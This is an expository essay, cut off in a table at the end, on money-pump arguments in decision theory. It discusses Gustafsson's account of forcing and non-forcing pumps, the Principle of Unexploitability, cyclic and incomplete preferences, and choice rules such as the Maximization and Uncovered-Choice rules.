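# The option to decline trades in money-pump arguments

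## Money pumps and two ways of being forced

In decision theory, the study of rational choice, a money-pump argument is an argument that a certain pattern of preferences is irrational. It describes a series of trades that an agent with those preferences would accept one by one, until it had paid for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, adds the conditions that the agent is otherwise rational and knows in advance what decision problem it faces. If the agent lacked this knowledge, the loss might show only that the other party knew more.

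Philosophers use money-pump arguments mainly to defend expected utility theory. On that theory, a rational agent's preferences fit some assignment of a number u(o), the utility, to each possible outcome o. The agent ranks prospects by the sum of u(o) × p(o) over all outcomes, where p(o) is the probability that the prospect gives to o. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, and "larger than" is never circular. So an agent violates the theory if they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or if they cannot rank two options at all. Defenders of the theory must explain what is wrong with such an agent, and money-pump arguments are one way to do so.

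### The dean and the three contracts

Gustafsson opens with a scene set in 1955, in which a candidate for a university post is in the dean's office. She already has an offer, contract A, which would make her a full professor at $5,000. There are two other contracts on the desk. Contract B is for an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is for an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B because the higher rank is worth more to her than $500, and she prefers B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in rank.

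The dean knows this and hints that the assistant professorship might be available for a payment. She pays him $20 and swaps A for C. He then remarks that he has heard she prefers the associate professorship, and she pays another $20 to swap C for B. Finally, he mentions her first offer, the full professorship, which she prefers to B, and she pays a third $20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean is already hinting at contract C again.

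At every step she moved to something she preferred, and she was right about what she was getting. Gustafsson attributes the problem to the structure of her preferences.

An earlier version of the story appears in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who thanked Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation for the inspiration. In it, a "cynical department head" gets a Mr. S. to pay $25 for the associate post rather than the assistant one, then to pay again for the full professorship. The story ends with Mr. S. on his way out and the department head recalling that Mr. S. prefers the assistant post to the full professorship. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes had already given their main reason for thinking such preferences irrational, which doesn't involve trading. They held that a rational choice selects an option to which the chooser prefers no other, and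 Mr. S.'s preferences leave no such option. Gustafsson doubts that they meant to show Mr. S. paying for something he could have kept. The text supports this doubt, because Mr. S. is choosing among three jobs and the story doesn't give him any of them to start with. Gustafsson traces the term "money pump" to a 1965 work by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips, which he also cites for the now-standard version, in which the agent already has something at the start.

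The argument doesn't depend on the dean being greedy. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, tells a similar story about an ice-cream seller who explains to his customer exactly what he is doing. The seller could just as well be a kindly old man who wants people to get the flavour they like and charges a token fee of their own choosing. The customer still loses money. It also doesn't matter how often anyone meets such a dean. Gustafsson holds that whether a person is rational should not depend on the situations she happens to face, so a single possible case in which her preferences work against her is enough to show that she is irrational.

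### Preferences, gaps and sourings

This literature takes "at least as preferred as", written X ≿ Y, as basic and uses it to define three other relations. An agent *strictly prefers* X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X is at least as preferred as Y but Y is not at least as preferred as X. The candidate, for example, has a strict preference between contracts A and B. An agent is *indifferent* between X and Y when each is at least as preferred as the other, as most people are between two crisp ten-dollar bills. An agent has a *preferential gap* between X and Y when neither is at least as preferred as the other. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who finds an apple and an orange so different that she cannot compare them. He takes a more serious example from Sartre, the choice between caring for one's mother and fighting for one's country.

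Indifference and a gap look alike from outside because in both cases the agent prefers neither option, but they differ in the effect of a small change. If a cent is added to one of two ten-dollar bills, a person who was indifferent between them now prefers that one. If Sartre's young man is offered slightly better boots for enlisting, he is as torn as before. The change can also be for the worse. Gustafsson defines a *souring* of an option as a version that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. For example, contract A less a $20 bribe is a souring of contract A. If A⁻ is a souring of A, a person with a gap between A and B may prefer A to A⁻ and yet have a gap between A⁻ and B too. Gustafsson notes that without some such difference in behaviour, one could replace every indifference in an orderly set of preferences with a gap and make the agent no easier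 to exploit.

Preferences are *incomplete* when they contain at least one gap. Davidson and his co-authors had already seen that a ban on gaps might be too strict, and wondered whether it makes sense to ask if the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*. They therefore applied the ban only within a given set of alternatives, which can be kept small enough that its members are comparable. Gustafsson defends the stronger claim that rational preferences over prospects have no gaps.

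Preferences are *cyclic* when they form a loop, as the candidate's do: A ≻ B, B ≻ C, and C ≻ A. Such preferences need not come from confusion or whim. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. She prefers the sweeter cup when she can taste the difference, and otherwise prefers less sugar for her health. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. A committed democrat who prefers whatever a majority prefers can also have cyclic preferences. If a third of the voters rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A.

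To show that an agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited, Gustafsson assumes that if she strictly prefers A to B, there is a souring A⁻ that is worse than A, perhaps only slightly, but that she still prefers to B (A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B). Otherwise she could avoid exploitation by never being willing to give up anything for a trade. What she gives up need not be money. Someone who does not care about having more money is not irrational to give it away, so the argument must show that she would lose something she does care about.

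### Reading a decision tree

Writers on the subject set out such trades as decision trees, which run from left to right. A square is a *choice node*, a point at which the agent decides. In Gustafsson's diagrams, going up from a square means accepting the trade on offer and going down means turning it down. (A circle, where there is one, marks a point at which chance decides.) His standard money pump has three squares and only one fee, charged on the last trade:

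| Choice node | Go up: accept | Go down: decline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap A for C and move to node 2 | Keep A |
| 2 | Swap C for B and move to node 3 | Keep C |
| 3 | Swap B for A⁻ | Keep B |

The tree can end in A, C, B or A⁻. A *myopic* agent treats each choice as if it were the only one she would ever make. At node 1 she prefers C to A and goes up. At node 2 she prefers B to C and goes up. At node 3 she prefers A⁻ to B and goes up again, ending with A⁻. If she had gone down at node 1, she would have ended with A.

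### Being forced by the situation and being forced by one's preferences

Every square in that tree has a downward branch, so the candidate could have declined to trade and kept contract A. David Lewis made the same observation about the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose money whatever happens. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes Lewis's remark about the sneaky bookmaker that "you can refuse to do business with him". Lewis did not think the option to refuse made the victim rational. In his view, her willingness to take the bets already showed that she held contradictory opinions about what the same transaction was worth.

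If the candidate can refuse, it is unclear in what sense she is forced to pay. "Forced" might mean two quite different things.

One is a *compelled exchange*, in which her circumstances force her to trade. Suppose the dean tears up contract A and tells her to sign B or C before she leaves the room. This removes the downward branch at node 1, so she can no longer decline. She gives up A whatever her preferences are, even if they are perfectly orderly.

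The other way of being forced comes from her preferences. Here the tree keeps all its downward branches, and the dean lets her leave whenever she likes. But at node 1 she prefers C to A, and if only that preference bears on her choice, staying with A would be irrational by her own standards. She can decline, but only by going against what her preferences require when each trade is considered on its own.

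Both uses occur in the literature, even in the work of one author. In a 2013 article Gustafsson considered Mr. S. facing a single choice among all three jobs, and stipulated that he is "forced to choose an alternative". That is force of circumstance: Mr. S. must take some job, though the stipulation leaves open which one. Levy objected that it also leaves open what Mr. S. prefers when all three are on the table, so that nobody can infer from the stipulation alone that he will be dissatisfied with his choice. In the 2022 book, by contrast, "forcing" is a technical term for the second kind of force, and it belongs to a family of four:

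- A money pump is *forcing* if, at each step, the agent is rationally required to go along with the exploitation.
- It is *permitting* if, at each step, the agent is rationally permitted to go along.
- It is *non-prohibiting* if, at each step, the agent is not rationally prohibited from going along.
- It is *non-forcing* if it is non-prohibiting and, at some step, the agent is not rationally required to go along.

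Every forcing pump is also permitting, and every permitting pump is also non-prohibiting. The non-forcing pumps are the non-prohibiting pumps that are not forcing. A pump that would otherwise be forcing is non-forcing if there is even one step at which the agent might rationally stop.

Gustafsson distinguishes "permitted" from "not prohibited" because of gaps. He holds that an agent who is indifferent between two options is rationally permitted to choose either. If she has a gap between them, he thinks each choice is neither rationally permitted nor rationally prohibited. Peterson (2007), in *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice*, holds instead that an agent may permissibly choose either of two things that are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable in value but neither is better and they are not equally good. As Gustafsson says, the disagreement has little effect on money pumps, since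 neither choice is irrational on either view.

Whether a tree is a forcing pump depends on how a rational agent is supposed to choose, as well as on the tree and her preferences. If she ought to judge each trade in isolation, the three-step tree above is forcing, because at every square she strictly prefers to accept. Gustafsson contrasts this with *naive* choice, in which the agent surveys all the endings she could reach, decides which are acceptable, and sets off towards one of them without asking whether she will stick to the plan. Since an agent with cyclic preferences can find something preferable to every ending, Gustafsson gives her a lenient rule, which excludes an ending only if she prefers some rival both to it and to every ending she likes less than it. On the natural assumption that she prefers C to A⁻ as well as to A, the rule excludes only A⁻, because she prefers A both to A⁻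 and to B, the only ending she likes less than A⁻. She may therefore aim for A and decline at once. But she may also aim for B and accept two trades. By then A is out of reach and she prefers A⁻ to B, so she pays. The tree is therefore permitting but non-forcing for a naive chooser. An agent who uses *backward induction*, predicting her later choices before she makes the first, never ends up with A⁻.

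With incomplete preferences, a pump can be non-forcing even at its last step. In Gustafsson's example, the agent starts with A and may swap it for B at the first square. If she does, she may swap B for A⁻ at the second. She has a gap between A and B and another between B and A⁻, but she prefers A to A⁻. Neither option at the second square is irrational, so she might finish with A⁻, having paid for what she could have kept, but she might equally stop at B. If she stops, the exploiter has only exchanged B for A, which may not benefit him and does not harm her in any way she would recognise. Gustafsson concludes that non-forcing pumps may be a problem for the agent but are implausible as schemes for taking her money.

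Gustafsson traces the distinction between forcing and non-forcing pumps to a 2010 paper he wrote with Nicolas Espinoza. The paper's subject, the *small-improvement argument*, helps explain why the distinction was needed. The argument starts from cases like that of the young man and the boots, where the agent prefers neither option and still has no preference after one is slightly improved. This shows that he was never indifferent, and if such an agent can be rational, then rationality does not require complete preferences. Gustafsson and Espinoza held that the argument's two main premises conflict. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) replies that changing one premise removes the conflict. The difference between "must accept" and "may accept" can be overlooked in a debate about cyclic preferences, where the agent strictly prefers each trade, but not in a debate about gaps in preferences.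 Peterson's 2007 pump already relied only on permission. Its central premise is that an agent may choose either of two things on a par, so it shows at most that she *can* lose money.

The online post *Money pumping* draws a parallel distinction between a money pump, in which every trade is either advantageous to the agent or indifferent, and a *strict* money pump, in which every trade is advantageous. According to the post, the difference doesn't matter in most situations, because the exploiter can make each indifferent trade advantageous by adding a tiny trinket, which he gets back later. This works for indifference because any sweetener, however small, breaks a tie. It is much less promising when the agent's preferences are incomplete, because a gap between two options can survive a small sweetener. The agent may then be no more obliged to trade than before, and a sweetener big enough to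 oblige him may cost the exploiter more than he can hope to recover. Incomplete preferences are thus the hard case for anyone who wants a loss that the agent is rationally bound to suffer.

A forcing pump could be called *self-enforcing*, because the exploiter doesn't need threats or physical constraint when the agent's own preferences lead her to make every trade. A non-forcing pump could be called an *opt-out* pump, because at some step she may rationally either stop or continue. A compelled exchange is neither, since it does not depend on her preferences.

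The dean can therefore guarantee a trade either by taking away contract A or by relying on a candidate who prefers something else to it. Gustafsson's main premise, the Principle of Unexploitability, rules out paying for what one could have had by declining every offer. Does an argument built on that premise need the first kind of forcing or the second?

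## What happens to the argument when the agent cannot keep its holding

A money-pump argument needs the kind of forcing that comes from the agent's preferences. Forcing that comes from the situation ruins it. A candidate who has no way to keep contract A may leave the dean's office poorer, but she hasn't paid for something she could have kept for free. This follows from the four conditions that Gustafsson builds into the Principle of Unexploitability:

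- X⁻ is a souring of X.
- The agent prefers X to X⁻.
- At some choice node, two plans are available to her. One of them, P, consists in refusing everything an exploiter offers. No other available plan does that, and P leaves her with X. The other plan, P⁻, leaves her with X⁻.
- She knows at that node what decision problem she faces.

When all four hold, a rational agent does not follow P⁻ from that node.

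The souring condition requires that the two endings differ only by a loss. Leaving with a different job is not enough, since a different job is not the old job minus something. The preference condition adds that the agent minds the loss, all things considered. The knowledge condition excludes agents who lose because someone withheld information from them. Rabinowicz (2006), in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*, describes the exploiter such arguments need as a clever bookie who doesn't know more than the agent. Gustafsson mentions a different proposal by Briggs, that the exploiter's behaviour must match what the agent expects. Under that proposal, the exploiter could know more than the agent, provided he never surprised her.

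The condition about walking away matters most here. A plan, in Gustafsson's sense, specifies what to choose at every node the agent can reach while following it, and it is available if she can follow it intentionally. Because P is the only plan that refuses every offer, X is the one thing she would have kept by refusing them all. We therefore measure her loss against X, rather than against the best result she could have reached by accepting some offers and refusing others.

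A plan can be available to the agent even if she can't be expected to follow it. Some decision theorists object that an agent with cyclic preferences cannot secure A, because she can't make her later self decline the later offers. Gustafsson replies that it is her cyclic preferences that stop her. This reply would not work if the dean had torn up the contract, because the obstacle would then lie outside her preferences.

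### An exchange the agent cannot refuse

Suppose the dean does tear up contract A. The candidate must sign B or C before she leaves, and he charges her $20 whichever she signs. Let B⁻ and C⁻ be the two contracts less the fee, and assume that $20 is too little to change how she ranks them. Her preferences are cyclic (A over B, B over C, C over A), so she chooses B⁻ over C⁻. She arrived with a full professorship and has now paid $20 to leave with an associate one.

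Suppose a second candidate in the same position prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. These preferences are transitive, but she also takes B⁻. She gives up the same contract, pays the same fee and leaves with the same job. If the loss showed that the first candidate's preferences were irrational, it would show the same about the second candidate's.

The Principle of Unexploitability doesn't apply to either agent. No available plan amounts to walking away, so there is no X they could have kept. B⁻ also isn't a souring of A, because it pays more than A.

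The case looks even more like a money pump if the dean offers B or C for nothing, or a fresh copy of contract A for $20 (A⁻). The orderly candidate prefers A⁻ to B and B to C, so she pays. Like the victim of a money pump, she ends with what she had a few minutes earlier, less $20. But she could not have had A for free after the dean tore it up, and Gustafsson says in another connection that it needn't be irrational to pay for something one can no longer have for free. The candidate with cyclic preferences prefers A⁻ to B, B to C and C to A⁻. She prefers no option to both of the others, so her ranking doesn't single out the one with a fee. If paying here were a sign of irrationality, it would count more clearly against the orderly candidate than against the cyclic one.

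An argument from losses therefore has to compare agents who violate a norm with agents who satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* makes this point about betting, citing Alan Hájek: a sure loss gives someone a reason to obey the laws of probability only if obeying them makes it possible to avoid such a loss. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) builds the comparison into the argument's mathematical premise, a theorem with one part about each kind of agent.

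Some betting arguments assume an agent who isn't allowed to refuse bets. They can assume this because a person whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability can state odds that no set of bets turns into a sure loss. In the dean's office example, every ranking of the contracts leads to the fee, so the fee can't show that one ranking is worse than another.

The principle concerns the plans available at a particular node, so it matters when the candidate is forced to trade. If the dean forces her into contract B and then lets her refuse everything else, she can no longer keep A, but an ordinary money pump can begin from B, which she could keep. Suppose instead that she may refuse the first trade but none of the later ones. Swapping A for C then commits her to going on to B and then to A⁻. Since she knows this, her first choice is between A and A⁻, and she keeps A.

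### Paying whatever one does

The condition about walking away might seem too strict. If an agent ends with X⁻ when some available plan would have given her X, why should it matter whether that plan consisted in refusing offers? A set-up that Gustafsson calls the Three-Way Money Pump illustrates the question. It comes from Cantwell's *The Pragmatic Stance, Whither Dutch Books and Money Pumps?* (2002) and an article he published the following year.

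The agent has the usual cyclic preferences and would make each exchange even at a small cost: A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B ≻ B⁻ ≻ C ≻ C⁻ ≻ A. At node 1, she chooses among three routes, each leading to one further choice.

| Route from node 1 | Choice she then faces | What she takes | Where she could have had it without the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| To node 2 | A⁻ or B | A⁻ | Node 4 |
| To node 3 | B⁻ or C | B⁻ | Node 2 |
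| To node 4 | C⁻ or A | C⁻ | Node 3 |

Each of the three routes ends in a fee for something she could have had for free on another route, so foresight does not help her.

Gustafsson nevertheless rejects this as an exploitation scheme. Suppose the agent starts with A. If she goes to node 2, she ends with A⁻ and has paid for what she could have kept. But she may instead go to node 4 and end with C⁻, which she prefers to A. The exploiter then has to hand over C to collect a small fee, and he may be worse off. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, add that it isn't clear whether anyone in this case profits at the agent's expense.

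A defender of Cantwell's set-up can answer that the agent took X⁻ when she could have had X, which looks bad enough no matter who profits. Gustafsson concedes that money pumps would be much easier to construct if this were a sufficient sign of irrationality. He rejects this test because people with faultless preferences would also fail it.

### The Infinite Money Pump

His example is an agent who simply likes money. She holds A and prefers A⁺ (A with some extra money) to A, A⁺⁺ to A⁺, and so on without end. An exploiter offers her A⁺ for A, then A⁺⁺ for A⁺, and so on through an infinite series. After any trade she can turn down the next offer and leave with what she has gained. But if she accepts every offer, she must return all the extra money and make a further payment, which leaves her with A⁻.

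If the agent stops after ten trades, she would have had more by stopping after eleven, and the same is true of any other number. If she never stops, she ends with less than she started with. So whatever she does, she forgoes a sure benefit, even though her preferences fit expected utility theory. Gustafsson concludes that forgoing a sure benefit cannot be a sign of irrationality, since otherwise every agent who prefers more money to less would count as irrational. He notes that a single choice among infinitely many options, each worse than some other, has the same effect.

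An agent can also forgo a benefit without being exploited in a short, finite case. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe an earlier decision tree of Rabinowicz's, in which an agent with cyclic preferences (A⁺ ≻ A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A⁺) starts with A. She may trade it for B, then B for C, then C for A⁺, and any refusal ends the series. She foresees that she would refuse the last trade, because she prefers C to A⁺. Trading B for C would therefore leave her with C, so she would stop at B, which she prefers. Since she also prefers A to B, she refuses the first trade. She misses the improvement from A to A⁺, but nobody has taken anything from her.

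The infinite case would still be a problem for money-pump arguments if an orderly agent had to accept every offer and end with A⁻. Gustafsson argues by contradiction that she doesn't have to. Suppose rationality required her to accept every offer. At the first node, she would predict that she would accept all the later offers, so she would end with A⁻ if she accepted now and keep A if she refused. She should therefore refuse, which contradicts the supposition. To show that accepting every offer isn't even permitted, he adds a cautious rule: it is irrational to choose one option over another if the first might rationally lead to something worse than anything the second might rationally lead to. If accepting every offer were permitted, the first trade might rationally lead to A⁻, while refusing it would yield A. The rule would then forbid the first trade, which is again a contradiction. Gustafsson's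 conclusion conflicts with the claim by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne that an agent who can neither bind herself nor influence her later choices is required to accept every offer.

This does not tell her where to stop. A policy of always taking the first exit would be dangerous, because the exploiter could add an earlier offer to go away for a small payment. Gustafsson only sketches an answer for such cases, which is that the agent should act on a reason she would still find compelling at the later nodes. "I don't want to pay for what I can keep for free" is such a reason. A plan to stop after a googolplex of trades is not, because by then she would see nothing special about that number and would want to go on. Every version of the answer requires her to refuse an offer at some point. If she could not refuse any, she would end with A⁻ however sensible her preferences were.

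The Infinite Money Pump refutes the claim that it is irrational to take X⁻ when one could have had X. It less clearly refutes the narrower claim that this is irrational when better-ordered preferences would have avoided it. In the Three-Way Money Pump, an agent who ranks A over B over C goes to node 4 and takes A without paying a fee. In the infinite series, she has no such way to avoid the loss. The narrower claim would therefore still count against cyclic preferences, and it would not depend on an option to decline. But the argument would then be about choosing badly from the available options rather than about exploitation.

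### One possible case is enough

So far the principle shows only that an agent who actually pays is irrational. To show that the same preferences are irrational in someone who never meets a dean, Gustafsson needs a second principle, Preferential Invulnerability. On this principle, if there is a possible situation in which certain preferences would themselves force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality, then some requirement of rationality rules out those preferences in every possible situation. This generalises his view that it doesn't matter how often anyone meets such a dean, because there is, as he puts it, no rational luck.

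This second principle needs the condition about walking away. Suppose rationality required never leaving a room with less than one brought in. A dean could tear up each candidate's contract and charge her for a new one, and she would then violate the requirement whatever she preferred. By Preferential Invulnerability, every set of preferences would therefore be irrational. Because the principle generalises from a single possible case, it works only with requirements that some agent could meet in every possible case.

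Many critics think that one possible case of exploitation is not enough to show that an agent is irrational. Pettigrew objects that the agent may think she is unlikely ever to face such a set-up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same doubt about bets: it is hard to see why the mere possibility of a loss should oblige someone to change her beliefs if she expects never to meet a clever bookmaker, or expects to refuse his bets if she does. Parfit adds that cyclic preferences may have good effects, and Halstead argues that bad practical results needn't be a sign of irrationality.

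Gustafsson answers that these objections address an argument he does not make. He uses the possible case to bring out a defect that cyclic preferences have anyway, not to show that orderly preferences are useful or that cyclic ones are likely to be expensive. The online post *a confusion about preference orderings* attributes this view to some proponents of money pumps, who care less about actual exploitation than about the inconsistency they think it reveals. A comparison with belief helps their case, since someone who believes both that a bridge is safe and that it is unsafe contradicts herself even if she never goes near it. But the comparison persuades only those who already think that a cycle of preferences resembles a contradiction. For anyone who holds that being rational means choosing well in the world one lives in, exploitation by a dean who never appears is no evidence of irrationality,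 and Gustafsson's appeal to rational luck mostly restates the disagreement.

Cantwell takes a position in between. He agrees that a bad outcome in a merely possible situation can show that preferences are unsound, but only if that situation is relevantly similar to the agent's own. He therefore concludes that such arguments cannot establish unconditional principles such as "always maximise expected utility", only principles that apply under certain conditions.

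Gustafsson's view still requires the situation to be possible, which he calls a substantial assumption. He discusses John Broome's example of someone choosing between staying at home, visiting Rome and climbing mountains. She prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to climbing. But if the only alternative to staying at home is climbing, she climbs, since staying would be cowardly. Suppose she also prefers climbing to staying-at-home-when-the-only-alternative-is-Rome. Her preferences then form a cycle, but nobody can offer her that last choice, because if climbing is on offer, Rome isn't the only alternative. So it seems that no exploiter could build the decision tree. Gustafsson replies that she may reasonably care about whether she is a coward, but not about the list of alternatives. If the option is redescribed as staying at home without being a coward, someone can offer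 it alongside climbing.

Philosophers also disagree about whether exploitability proves irrationality. In *Money pump with foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz bases his doubt on a comparison between cyclic preferences and violations of Reflection, roughly the principle that one's present degrees of belief should agree with those one expects to have later. A bookmaker can exploit someone who violates Reflection, yet a person who knows that a drug will soon make her overconfident seems right not to adopt her future opinions in advance. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) left the question open, saying that it would need another paper.

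### An agent who never pays

An agent with cyclic preferences might try to avoid a loss by accepting every free exchange, going from A to C to B and back to A, and refusing only to give anything up along the way. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y would still prefer some souring of X to Y. He calls this assumption Unidimensional Continuity of Preference and treats it as a requirement of rationality.

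*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, another online post, objects that arbitrarily small payments need not exist. An agent might prefer A to B but not think the difference worth even the smallest available payment. Gustafsson sees a version of this problem. His requirement would forbid a rational agent to care only about things that come in indivisible steps, such as the smallest coin or the smallest noticeable difference in pleasure. He therefore offers a weaker requirement, on which the agent need only accept some chance of paying. The exploiter then collects only some of the time but still risks nothing.

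The post replies that arbitrarily small chances need not exist either, because someone has to produce them physically. Thirty tosses of a fair coin give a chance of about one in a billion. But if the agent's margin is one divided by Graham's number, an integer far too large to write out, nobody could toss enough coins. A commenter suggests that a cheap lottery ticket should be small enough for practical purposes, and the reply is that this depends only on the agent's preferences.

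This physical point does little damage to Gustafsson's argument, which needs only a possible situation and treats sourings as possibilities rather than existing things. The post also makes a stronger suggestion, that the agent might have no margin at all. She might use her cycle only to break ties, and prefer B to A whenever A carries any cost or any chance of one. No exploiter can make her pay, and Gustafsson can only reply that a strict preference with no margin is itself irrational. The post's estimate of what follows from this is "Probably nothing." Such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one who is indifferent among A, B and C, except that she always picks the same option from any pair and would trade round the circle for free any number of times.

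## Cyclic preferences in a single choice that includes keeping

Suppose the dean now offers all three contracts at once instead of one at a time, charges nothing, and lets the candidate take whichever she likes. She already holds contract A, so she can decline to trade by choosing A. The dean will make no later offers. Her preferences are still cyclic: she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Keeping A is now one option among three, and she prefers C to it. But she also prefers B to C, and A to B. It makes no difference which contract she came in with. If she had arrived with B, she would have preferred A to keeping it, and if she had arrived with C, she would have preferred B.

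Gustafsson states the most natural rule for getting from preferences to choices, the Maximization Rule. Under this rule, an agent may rationally choose an option X if and only if no available option Y is preferred to X (Y ≻ X). When A, B and C are all available, the rule permits none of them, so it doesn't permit keeping, whichever of the three the agent holds.

Under the rule, the candidate must keep her contract, A, if the dean offers only B, and must swap if he offers only C. If he tears up A and makes her choose between B and C, she must take B. But if he offers both and lets her keep A, the rule permits none of the three, because A completes the cycle.

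### An argument without the trades

Gustafsson's 2013 article, *The Irrelevance of the Diachronic Money-Pump Argument for Acyclicity*, uses this kind of choice to argue against cyclic preferences. ("Diachronic" means extended over time.) Critics had two standard objections to money pumps. Frederic Schick said that the victim might see where the trades were leading and refuse any more. Edward McClennen said that she might resolve in advance to avoid the trades that would lead to her exploitation. According to Levy, Gustafsson replies that both objections concern a part of the argument that can be dropped. The sequence of trades matters only because it leads the agent to choose against her own preferences, and the lost money just makes this vivid. If she faces all three options at once, she also chooses against her preferences, whatever she takes. She then has no later trades to refuse or plan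 for, so the objections no longer apply.

Gustafsson's stipulation that Mr. S. must take one of the three jobs is unnecessary if he already holds one of them, because refusing to choose then amounts to keeping that job. The argument therefore doesn't depend on forcing him to trade.

In his 2022 book, Gustafsson suggests that Davidson and his co-authors meant to illustrate only that Mr. S. would regret whichever of the three options he chose. He adds that such regret may itself be a sign of irrationality, and refers to Gordon Tullock's 1964 version of the argument.

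But Gustafsson's book also makes it harder to call the sequence irrelevant. In the book, the agent's mistake is to pay for something she could have kept for free, and the single choice involves no payment. The candidate can take C and leave with a job she prefers to the one she brought, so she does not violate the Principle of Unexploitability. If the mistake in the sequence is paying, then it matters whether she can avoid paying by refusing or planning, and the stock objections are relevant. They are irrelevant only if the mistake is choosing something when one prefers another available option. Gustafsson does not treat that as enough to show irrationality, because there is an infinite series in which an agent who simply likes money always forgoes some benefit.

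### Do preferences between pairs settle a choice among three?

The single-choice argument also requires that the candidate's preferences between pairs of contracts still hold when all three are available. Levy denies that we can take this for granted, and uses the point to adapt the two familiar objections to money pumps. The first objection is that exploiters are rare. Levy's version is that few people with cyclic preferences face a choice that is bound to disappoint them, because preferences often vary with the alternatives. The second objection is that an agent can defeat the exploiter with a little forethought. In Levy's version, she can choose among three options without consulting her pairwise preferences, for instance at random.

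Levy uses Broome's example of Maurice, a traveller whose options are staying home, visiting Rome and going to the mountains. When all three are available, Maurice can happily choose Rome, because going there looks cultured rather than cowardly.

One could reply that Maurice's preferences aren't cyclic, because "home when the alternative is Rome" and "home when the alternative is climbing" are different options. Levy accepts that some cases work like this. But if we could always redescribe options this way, nobody could have cyclic preferences, and a ban on them would rule nothing out. So there must be agents for whom C-rather-than-A and C-rather-than-B differ only in name, and who must treat them as equivalent. Levy claims that even such an agent may regard C differently when it is available alongside both A and B. She may then choose A without preferring anything else on the menu to it.

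This last claim is the weakest part of the reply. If it doesn't matter to her whether C's rival is A or B, it is hard to see why it should matter that C has both as rivals. Gustafsson defends the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, which counts two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them, so C is the same outcome on every menu unless she may reasonably care about something in the menu itself. The claim that troublesome choices are rare doesn't help much either, since Gustafsson needs only one possible case.

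Levy's underlying point is stronger. A preference between two things doesn't by itself say how to choose among three, and an experiment by Kenneth May shows how this can happen. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, describes it. May asked 62 college students to compare three hypothetical marriage partners two at a time. The partners stood in a different order on each of three criteria:

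| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | First | Third | Second |
| y | Second | First | Third |
| z | Third | Second | First |

Seventeen students made cyclic choices, and all of them chose x over y, y over z and z over x. Random answers would have produced about as many cycles in the opposite direction. May's explanation was that these students chose whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria. That method settles every choice between two partners. It doesn't settle the choice among all three, because x is the most intelligent, y the best-looking and z the richest, so none is better than both rivals on two criteria. This supports Levy, because nothing in the method forces the students into a choice they would regret. It also gives some support to Gustafsson, because preferences formed in this way provide no guidance when all the options are available.

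Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, objects more radically that a single choice cannot involve a cycle at all. If someone's pairwise comparisons are transitive, we can derive a ranking of all three jobs from them, and we can also imagine him producing that ranking in one act. On Piper's reading, Gustafsson assumes by analogy that the same is true of cyclic comparisons. Piper answers that if Mr. S. makes only one choice, the job he takes is the one he most prefers, and any ranking he produces in that act is transitive. Piper adds that if he brings conflicting preferences with him, he must have chosen on earlier occasions, so the case extends over time.

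This objection assumes the theory of revealed preference, on which people's choices reveal their preferences and are the only test of them. Piper acknowledges the assumption and attributes the theory to Davidson and his co-authors. Yet Piper says in a footnote that there is more than sufficient reason to reject the theory, because a single act can hardly reveal two inconsistent preferences. Piper thinks that even without the theory it is "highly improbable" that anyone could derive a ranking for a single choice from a cyclic series. But Gustafsson understands a preference as a disposition to rank two options a certain way if one were to compare them. The candidate can have three such dispositions before the dean says anything, just as someone can know what she would order from each of three menus before entering a restaurant. On this view, cyclic preferences can exist at a single moment,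 and Piper's objection fails.

The 2013 argument is therefore right that an agent can have cyclic preferences at a single choice, and that if those preferences govern the choice, then for every option there is another that the agent prefers. But the argument needs a further premise to show that pairwise preferences must govern a choice among three options, and it doesn't include one.

### Rules that always permit something

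Some rules permit a choice from the full menu, but when preferences are cyclic, any such rule must either violate Amartya Sen's property α or go against the person's preference in some pair. Property α says that if one may choose an option from a large menu, one may also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it. Suppose the candidate may keep A when all three contracts are on the desk. By property α, she may also keep A when the dean removes B, even though she prefers C, the only other contract left. The same reasoning applies to choosing B or C from the full menu. The Maximization Rule satisfies property α and follows her preferences in every pair, but it does not permit a choice from every menu. Levy notes that the 2013 argument requires property α or something stronger.

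The Uncovered-Choice Rule, which Gustafsson takes from Thomas Schwartz, gives up property α instead. It is the lenient rule that Gustafsson's naive chooser followed in the three-step tree. Under this rule, a rival rules out an option X only if it "covers" X, meaning that the chooser prefers the rival both to X and to every available option she likes less than X.

When A, B and C are the only options, none of them is covered. For example, she prefers C to A, but C doesn't cover A, because she prefers A to B and doesn't prefer C to B. She may therefore keep A or take either of the others.

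Now suppose the dean adds a fourth contract, A⁻, a fresh copy of A for a $20 fee. Assume she prefers A to A⁻, A⁻ to B, and C to A⁻.

| Option | Options she likes less | Rivals she prefers to it | Does she prefer one of these rivals to everything in the second column? | Verdict |
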